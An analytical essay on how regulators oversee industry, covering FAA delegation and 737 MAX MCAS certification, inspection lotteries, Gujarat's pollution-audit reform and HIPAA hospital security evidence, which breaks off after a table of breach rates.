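The FAA delegates because it lacks the staff and much of the specialist knowledge to do the work itself. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) on the aviation blog View from the Wing. An engineer who has worked on a flight control system for years also knows more about how it might fail than an official who first sees it in a safety document.

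### How MCAS passed certification

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to its 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the engines had to go further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres their new position pushed the nose up, which could lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

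Aircraft designers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure must be: about once in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure and once in a billion for a catastrophic one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which was too low to require a second sensor as a backup. The rating assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem, and FAA guidance assumed they would react within four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA.

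The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to low speeds. It could also activate repeatedly. Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures, and its hazard table still listed the 0.6-degree limit.

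The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down. An earlier version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker used at least two sensors, acted once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the control column. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked whether the failure of a single sensor would be dangerous. In June 2016, a colleague incorrectly told another engineer that MCAS would shut down if the reading was faulty.

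The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but few of its staff knew that Boeing had made it more powerful. In 2013 Boeing employees had agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing engineer representing the FAA approved the plan. On the day Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. FAA test pilots knew, but the engineers responsible for certification and the staff who set pilot training did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, which covers a 2020 review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The FAA had at first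 planned to review the two safety analyses that covered MCAS itself, but it delegated both in the last months before certification.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. Its lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly disclosed it to regulators by name and described it as new. An international panel of regulators concluded that separate groups within the FAA had received the information in fragments, so nobody there saw its full significance. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*, the inspector general found that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from an earlier model. Boeing had not identified MCAS as one.

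After the first crash, Boeing listed the missing analyses in a presentation to the FAA and concluded that none of the omissions broke a rule. A draft FAA review in February 2019 also found no non-compliance. The committee's Republican leaders similarly said in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the FAA had followed its procedures, but that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluation. An aircraft could therefore comply with the rules even though one faulty sensor could lead to a crash.

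### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, without mentioning MCAS. In early December the FAA estimated the risk that remained with the directive in place but the software unchanged.

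It used a procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). In simplified form, the calculation is:

expected crashes = remaining flight hours of the fleet × sensor failures per flight hour × chance that the crew fails to recover

The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years, and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a sensor failure. From these assumptions it projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. That is about 190 deaths per crash, because the FAA assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board and five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. If one sensor failure in 100 leads to a crash, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 sensor failures over the life of the fleet.

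An estimate above 0.02 crashes obliges the FAA to issue at least a directive, which it had already done. It let the aircraft keep flying because Boeing expected to have new software by July 2019. A rough calculation suggests why the short-term risk may have seemed small. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes amount to one for every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months add up to 233 such years, so the expected number of crashes before the fix was about 0.025, or a 1-in-40 chance of a crash. But that figure is directly proportional to the assumption about pilots:

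| Crews who fail to recover | Expected crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.25 |

There was little evidence for the assumption that crews would fail only 1 time in 100. The day before the crash, a different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, so one of the two crews known to have faced it had failed. Neither had seen the directive, and two cases are far too few to give a rate, but they should have cast doubt on the assumption. The simulator result should have done so too, if Boeing had shared it. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian he had once chosen a similar figure for another aircraft. The pilots he consulted gave widely different answers, and he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable middle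 value. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

Congress later ordered an outside review of the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) could not assess the 737 MAX calculation because FAA managers declined to discuss it. The reviewers found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. They made 13 recommendations, including better data on how crews perform, guidance on uncertain inputs and independent review of important cases.

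On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX operating as Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft since the Lion Air crash. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, after other major regulators had done so. By then, some FAA engineers had estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*. Officials set this estimate aside because it lacked detailed flight data and managers had not reviewed it. The inspector general, however, found that the FAA was waiting for better data and had not overridden an internal recommendation, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

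### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can take control of an aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features, and must approve each member of a manufacturer's certification unit. The law also bans managers from putting undue pressure on those members. These provisions respond closely to what went wrong with MCAS, but their effect on accidents is unknown. US airlines had only six fatal crashes from 2013 to 2022, most of them unrelated to design, so any effect could take decades to appear in accident data.

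The next major failure was in production. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft only two months earlier (DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production*, 2024). The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair and closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the removal, so nothing prompted an inspector to check. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and barred Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production (FAA, 2024).

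The FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019, so its own inspectors were approving each new aircraft when this one left the factory. Delegation of the final certificate was therefore not to blame in this case. Regardless of who signs the certificate, bolts hidden behind a cabin wall are hard to check at the end of production.

### The dispute over delegation

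Critics argue that Boeing's representatives have a conflict of interest because they judge their employer's work while its managers control their careers. Auditors paid by the firms they audit and AI developers that assess their own models have the same conflict. In November 2018 the FAA opened a case against Boeing over undue pressure on members of the company's certification unit, and the agency later rejected Boeing's response. Delegation can also keep information from the regulator. The engineer who asked about the single sensor did not tell the FAA, because no rule required it.

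The FAA delegates work mainly because it is short of staff, and the shortage can also lead it to delegate work it should keep. In late 2018 Boeing decided to stop fitting copper foil that protected the wings of its 787 from lightning. FAA specialists rejected the change in February 2019, but their managers reversed the decision a week later. One employee objected that the agency was delegating the safety assessment because it could not keep up with the delivery schedule, and was eroding safety "without the ability to assess the residual risk".

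Yet the same case suggests that taking work back from manufacturers would not be enough, since FAA managers made the final decision. They had also approved the 737 MAX's rudder cable protection against the advice of at least 18 of the agency's own officials. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure before the aircraft returned to service. Supporters of delegation can also point out that most of the long fall in accidents happened while manufacturers' employees were making findings for the government. To end delegation, the FAA would have to hire many engineers with the same specialist knowledge, most of whom work for the companies it regulates.

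The FAA has since returned much of Boeing's authority. In May 2025 it renewed the company's general authorisation for three years. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787 in alternate weeks. Boeing had lost the power to issue them for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. Over eight months, Boeing and the FAA produced comparable quality findings, according to FAA (2026). Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again issued all the certificates for both models.

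This was a stronger basis than the FAA had for an earlier plan to restore the authority in 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the earlier plan had no objective criteria and, for the 787, relied on three inspections. Alternating weeks made the comparison fairly balanced, because aircraft from the same production lines went to both groups. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, and the trial measured production defects rather than accidents. It also covered only the final check on finished aircraft, while the MCAS mistakes occurred during design approval.

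## Field experiments on inspections and paid auditors

Aircraft certification leaves no uncertified group for comparison, but most other regulators can check only a fraction of the sites they oversee, and some choose those sites at random. California's workplace inspectors did this for a decade. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator let researchers change how private auditors worked at a random half of the plants in a trial.

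### Random inspections in California

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because something has just gone wrong there. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, even though the inspections did not cause them. Their injury rates also tend to fall afterwards, because an unusually bad year is normally followed by a more typical one. Choosing workplaces at random avoids both problems. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen.

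All were single-site firms. For each inspected firm, the researchers looked for a control firm in the same industry and region, choosing the one closest in size if there were several. They then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which employers' insurers handle, rather than from the logs that employers must keep, because inspectors often order fuller logs, which raises the recorded count. Levine (2012), who presented the study to Congress, gave the example of very large factories, whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

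Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the controls, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, converted to percentages from the published logarithmic scale, are about 2% to 16% for the number of injuries and about 8% to 40% for their cost. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

A review by the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as "moderate" because the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA randomly selected firms. They had to choose controls from all uninspected firms, so the controls may include some that Cal/OSHA had selected but never inspected. However, the two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely.

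The researchers also looked for damage to the firms' business:

| Measure | Estimated effect of inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

A job loss of more than about 0.5% is therefore unlikely, but the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some firms can also suffer losses that an average doesn't show. *Heterogeneous enforcement*, a working paper that matches fined workplaces with similar unfined ones, estimates that those fined more than $100 per worker lost about 1% of their jobs and became 70% more likely to close, while those with low fines became less likely to close.

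Levine estimated that each inspection saved very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. This is lower than the $355,000 in Harvard's summary of the study (2012) because he had switched to newer estimates of what injuries cost. The calculation assumes that all injury costs fall by 26%. If they fell by 8%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the saving would be about $70,000. That is still far more than the cost of a federal inspection in the 2000s, which was about $3,400, excluding what the employer spends on improvements.

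The study measures the effect of an inspection, which is narrower than the effect of the safety rules. It does not count any injuries that the rules prevent at firms that comply without being inspected, or any injuries that firms prevent because they fear an inspection.

The focus of an inspection also seems to matter. Since 1991 California has required employers to run an injury prevention programme, a process rule of a kind prone to symbolic compliance. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, report that inspectors cited employers for breaking this rule more often than any other in almost every year. But they mostly checked whether a written programme existed. When they cited an employer for breaking one of the rule's specific safety provisions, injuries there fell by at least 20% over the next two years, according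 to Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*. Inspectors issued such citations in only 5% of inspections. Part of the fall may be recovery from a bad year, since employers were not cited at random. John Mendeloff, the lead researcher, told Insurance Journal (2012) that inspectors should ask employers why their programme had not prevented the violations and injuries found on the visit.

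### Larger studies of inspections

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a much bigger lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, is more cautious. Its *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* relies on the analysis the researchers specified in advance, which covers 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Over four years, workplaces chosen in the lottery had 3% fewer injuries involving time off work than those not chosen. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.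 This comparison probably understates the effect of a visit, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces and also visited 24% of the others within three years. The higher estimate adjusts for this, but the adjustment is difficult because the later visits had less time to take effect.

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same federal programme by comparing workplaces with injury rates just above and just below the cutoff OSHA used to prioritise inspections. Inspections cut the rate of injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer by 20% in the following year. Li and Singleton found no effect in later years or on other injury rates.

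Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (confidence interval 3% to 43%). Many of those studies did not select workplaces at random, so the smaller figures from the two lotteries (3% to about 9%) are probably a better guide.

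### Changing how auditors work in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a system of private environmental audits because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the system had safeguards, such as barring an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowing the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

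But neither the board nor the plants nor the auditors thought the reports were reliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of plant. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

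Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
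- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

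Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges would have found a similar share there if plants had been doing just enough to comply, so the auditors were evidently making up readings that would pass without attracting attention.

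Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the trial.

### How much the plants cut pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, which a research summary by Duflo and colleagues describes as a 28% reduction. The confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to about 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in water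 pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest, and many of them remained over the limit, so a regulator that counted only compliant readings would have missed most of the benefit. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from accurate reports because the board kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

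Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, although the cost figure leaves out part of what plants spent on reducing pollution. The Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An auditor chosen by the client has a reason to be lenient, because a lenient auditor is more likely to be hired again. Price competition makes this worse, because when both sides already know what the report will conclude, the auditor can charge less by skipping the measurements. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired the auditor directly. The same arrangement is normal for SOC 2 reports on suppliers' computer security and for outside audits of AI developers.

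The parts of the Gujarat reform were meant to support each other. Without checks, auditors would probably have kept the higher pay or passed it back to the plants. Checks would have had less effect if plants could still choose their auditor, since auditors known for leniency would still have won business. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, their fees would not have covered the cost of the work. The trial tested the parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the comparison is over time and not randomised.

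There are reasonable objections to extending the reform. An accountant may need a long time to learn a large company's books, and frequent reassignment would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors when Congress reformed the industry in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Another objection is that large audit firms have valuable reputations to protect, which should keep them honest. Duflo and colleagues respond that in the United States even markets with very few firms have not produced reliable reports without oversight. The checkers could also become corrupt, and a two-year trial is too short to tell whether they would.

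### When extra inspections achieved little

Another experiment in Gujarat was less successful. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested whether more frequent visits by the board's own inspectors could reduce pollution. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 plants for enough extra inspections to reach the legal minimum, which more than doubled the number of visits. These plants were also more than twice as likely to be cited for a violation, but their compliance rose only slightly.

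The researchers attribute this to poor targeting. The extra visits were assigned at random, whereas the board normally concentrated on the plants it expected to pollute most. It visited some of those up to ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. Using a model fitted to the trial's data, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about OSHA's lottery, estimating that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most.

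Random visits still reduced injuries in California. One likely reason is that Cal/OSHA randomly selected workplaces only from dangerous industries, so its inspectors usually found hazards to fix. Employers also save money when fewer workers are hurt, whereas treating a plant's wastewater mainly benefits its neighbours.

### Publicising violations

Inspections can also influence firms that inspectors never visit. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces. Similar workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations after a press release, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), and fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections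 to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

The improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions. Johnson argues that this is because bad publicity gives workers more bargaining power, which unions help them use. Publicity might therefore achieve much less when a firm's victims have no such power, as with people living downstream of a factory.

This kind of deterrence can also cause the inspection lotteries to understate the total benefit of enforcement. If uninspected firms become safer because they hear about penalties elsewhere, the difference in safety between inspected and uninspected firms shrinks.

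### Certified safety-management systems

Many firms voluntarily pay an outside body to certify how they manage safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, studied OHSAS 18001, a standard that required certain procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data for US workplaces.

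The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. The researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and used a difference-in-differences comparison to estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. This is evidence that process standards can improve safety, and that a certificate can be meaningful even when the client pays for it. ISO 45001, the newer standard based on OHSAS 18001, may have similar benefits.

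The estimate is less reliable than one based on random assignment, because a firm may seek a certificate at the same time as it hires a better safety manager or buys safer machines, and matching on past records cannot separate these effects. The firms also volunteered, so a law that forced reluctant firms to get certified might achieve less.

Schemes that admit only firms with good records are even harder to judge. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs accept only workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average. Levine imagines 100 firms with average injury rates adopting the programme's methods, which have no effect. Some would have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those could join. The members' records would show an improvement that the methods had not caused.

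### Rare harms and deliberate attacks

The federal lottery could detect small effects only because injuries were common. Arnold Ventures reports that a visit prevented 0.8 injuries, or 4%, which implies about 20 serious injuries per workplace over four years and more than 250,000 in the whole trial. Even with that many injuries, the result was borderline. For accidents that happen at only one firm in a hundred each year, a trial of the same size could reliably detect only a reduction of more than a fifth.

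Injuries are easy to notice, and compensation claims record them independently of the inspector. Diseases caused by work can take years to appear, and Schubert and colleagues found no recent study of whether inspections prevent them. A stolen password or a copied database may never be discovered.

None of these trials involved an outside attacker, so a 9% fall in injuries gives little idea of how inspections would affect the number of break-ins. A security control can become less effective as burglars or hackers find ways around it, a problem that doesn't arise with a guard on a saw.

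The trials cover deception by the regulated firm. Surprise checks were valuable because Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors would visit and could have run their pollution controls only on those days, much as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory tests.

The lesson about auditors' incentives is likely to carry over to other kinds of risk better than the size of any reduction in harm, because a client's power to choose a lenient auditor does not depend on the type of risk. But the reform relied on a second team being able to repeat the measurement. A second team could also check whether a company has switched on a second login factor, but it would find it much harder to check a judgement that a risk assessment is adequate, since two honest experts may disagree. The plants also had reason to expect penalties for a bad report, because the board had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them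 in the year before the trial.

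## Security rules for US hospitals

Hospitals have to protect patient data from both criminals and careless staff. Federal security rules have applied to US hospitals since 2005, and since 2009 hospitals have also had to report every breach that affects 500 or more people, so researchers can compare security measures with reported breaches. But because the rules apply to all hospitals at once, this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the inspection lotteries.

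### What the law requires

US hospitals must follow the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule covers electronic patient data held by healthcare providers, health insurers and clearinghouses, which convert medical bills into standard formats. Its central requirement is a risk analysis, in which each organisation must accurately and thoroughly assess how someone could expose, alter or destroy its patient data. The organisation must then reduce those risks to a "reasonable and appropriate level". This is close to a limit on residual risk, but the organisation decides what level is reasonable.

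The rule also lists specific measures and labels each one "required" or "addressable". Every hospital must implement the required measures, such as giving each user a unique identity. A hospital must adopt an addressable measure, such as encrypting stored records, if it is reasonable in the circumstances. Otherwise, the hospital must record why it is not and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. Hospitals must also verify users' identities, but the rule does not specify how, so it does not explicitly require a second login factor.

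From 2011, hospitals had a financial reason to confirm that they had done the risk analysis. Congress had allocated nearly $40 billion to encourage the use of electronic health records, and hospitals and doctors qualified for payments by attesting, or formally declaring themselves, that they made "meaningful use" of the records. According to SOAPware's *Protect Electronic Health Information*, which reproduces the federal text for doctors, doctors had to confirm that they had conducted or reviewed a HIPAA risk analysis, installed security updates as necessary and corrected the deficiencies they had identified. Hospitals had to make a similar statement.

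Federal audits suggest that many risk analyses were poor or missing. In 2016 and 2017 the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA within the US Department of Health and Human Services, reviewed documents from 166 providers, insurers and other organisations covered by the law and 41 of their suppliers. It scored each from 1, for full compliance, to 5, for no serious attempt to comply (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2018). *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* reports that 86% of the covered organisations failed on risk analysis and 94% on risk management, the follow-up step of reducing the risks. The suppliers did little better. In the office's *Report on 2016-2017 HIPAA Audits*, 28 of the 41 scored 4 or 5 for risk management and none scored 1.

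The failure rate suggests that a yes on the form was poor evidence of a thorough analysis. It does not show how many attestations were false, because the audited group included insurers and small practices, some of which had never claimed a meaningful-use payment.

The Office for Civil Rights' audits covered only 8 of 180 HIPAA requirements, and the office had carried out none since 2017, according to Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024). The department's inspector general found that two of the eight requirements concerned the Security Rule's administrative duties and none concerned physical or technical protection. HHS OIG's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* concluded that the audits could not demonstrate a reduction in risk.

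### Did more security technology prevent breaches?

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tested whether hospitals with more security technology had fewer breaches. They followed most US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, with 5,882 in the final year, and recorded 938 breaches. They measured security by counting how many of ten technologies each hospital used, including firewalls, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint scanners.

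Hospitals with more of these technologies were more likely to have a breach at the start of the period, and their risk did not fall afterwards. Angst and colleagues suspected that the average combined two kinds of hospital: "substantive" adopters, which built security into their daily work, and "symbolic" adopters, which installed it largely for show. Nobody had observed which kind each hospital was, so they inferred it with a statistical model.

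The researchers modeled the hospitals as two hidden groups, each with its own trend in the chance of a breach. They used each hospital's breach record to estimate how likely it was to belong to each group, and only afterward checked which traits predicted membership. The group with steeply rising risk contained more hospitals that were small, old, for-profit, religious, non-teaching, part of small hospital systems, or slow to adopt new technology. The researchers identified this group as the symbolic adopters.

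In the symbolic group, risk rose faster at hospitals with more security technology, while in the substantive group extra technology had no statistically significant effect on the trend. Neither group showed the reduction in breaches that the researchers had expected, and they describe the benefit of substantive adoption as preventing risk from getting worse.

The evidence that symbolic adoption caused the breaches is weak. The model classified hospitals as symbolic adopters based on their breach records, so those records cannot also confirm that their security was symbolic. Poor equipment, bad luck or a greater appeal to thieves could produce the same trend. The hospitals' traits offer some independent support, since the researchers had predicted most of them from theory. But they had also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, found the opposite, and explained afterwards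 why teaching hospitals might need well-integrated systems.

The symbolic group also seems to have been very small. In the model, its annual chance of a breach by 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, but only 121 hospitals, or 2%, had a recorded breach that year. If the model's estimate is right, the symbolic group contained at most about 320 hospitals, roughly 5% of the total.

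The way the researchers counted breaches could have shaped such a small group. They recorded a breach in a hospital system as a breach at every member hospital, because most systems share an index of patients. This gave 515 breached hospitals for 2005–2010, whereas an earlier study using the same databases counted 234. Repeated breaches at a few chains could therefore look like a pattern across many hospitals. For-profit ownership, which is common among chains, was by far the strongest predictor of membership, multiplying the odds by about 80. However, hospitals in smaller systems were more likely to be in the group, so chains do not fully explain it.

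Other data do not fit the profile well. In *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, teaching hospitals made up 61% of the observations from breached hospitals and 7% of those from hospitals that were never breached. The breached hospitals were also larger and spent about three times as much on computer equipment and software. Large teaching hospitals have more records to lose and more people with access to them.

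This may also help explain why more security technology was associated with more breaches. A hospital with a lot of data may buy more protection and still suffer more attacks. Intrusion detection can also raise the recorded count by revealing breaches that another hospital would miss. Angst and colleagues tested whether hospitals were buying technology in response to breaches by comparing spending and breaches in different years, and the results barely changed. The test makes that form of reverse causation less likely, but it does not account for differences between hospitals in size, data or detection. The study is stronger evidence that the number of security products is a poor measure of protection than that the products are useless.

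### What happened after hospitals attested

Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security among those with mature security operations. They measured compliance by how compliant the hospitals perceived themselves to be.

In 2018 the same two researchers published a stronger test. They matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of meaningful use with similar ones that had not, then used difference-in-differences to compare their breaches. The results depended on the type of breach:

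| Type of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement the next year |
| Internal and accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal and malicious | No link found | No link found |

The fall in external breaches is some of the best evidence that the programme improved security. Hospitals may have installed overdue updates and fixed known weaknesses while preparing to attest, which would improve security once rather than continuously. Accidents rose temporarily, as one would expect while staff learn a new system. It is less clear how attestation would stop an employee with access to records from deliberately misusing them.

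Matching does not fully remove selection effects, because hospitals that were ready to attest may already have been improving their computer systems. Attestation also covered a set of requirements, most of them about using electronic records rather than securing them, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the risk analysis.

Kim and Kwon (2019), in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches*, found that adopting electronic records made a breach of patient information about three times as likely, mostly because of accidents. Working towards meaningful use, as distinct from attesting to it, did not significantly change the total number of breaches but raised the risk of accidental ones by 77%. The increases were greater at larger hospitals. Record systems with more components were not necessarily riskier, so Kim and Kwon blamed digitised data and the way people used it.

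Electronic records raised the inherent loss (L) in the residual risk formula, while the security requirements were meant to reduce the share of that loss that remained. A hospital could therefore have better security after joining the programme and still have more breaches than when it kept its records on paper. The programme may still be worthwhile, because electronic records can also improve care, but a full account of its effects has to include both the higher inherent loss and any improvement in security.

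### Extending the rules to suppliers

Hospitals pass patient data to billing companies, cloud providers and many other suppliers, which HIPAA calls business associates. Until 2013, most of these firms were accountable only to their customers, through contracts. New federal rules then made them directly liable under the Security Rule and gave them until September of that year to comply.

Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Profiles in patient privacy protection*, compared suppliers with healthcare providers, which HIPAA already covered. The figures are average reported breaches per month:

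| | Before the deadline | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 3.57 | 2.84 | −0.73 |
| Healthcare providers | 13.27 | 22.57 | +9.30 |

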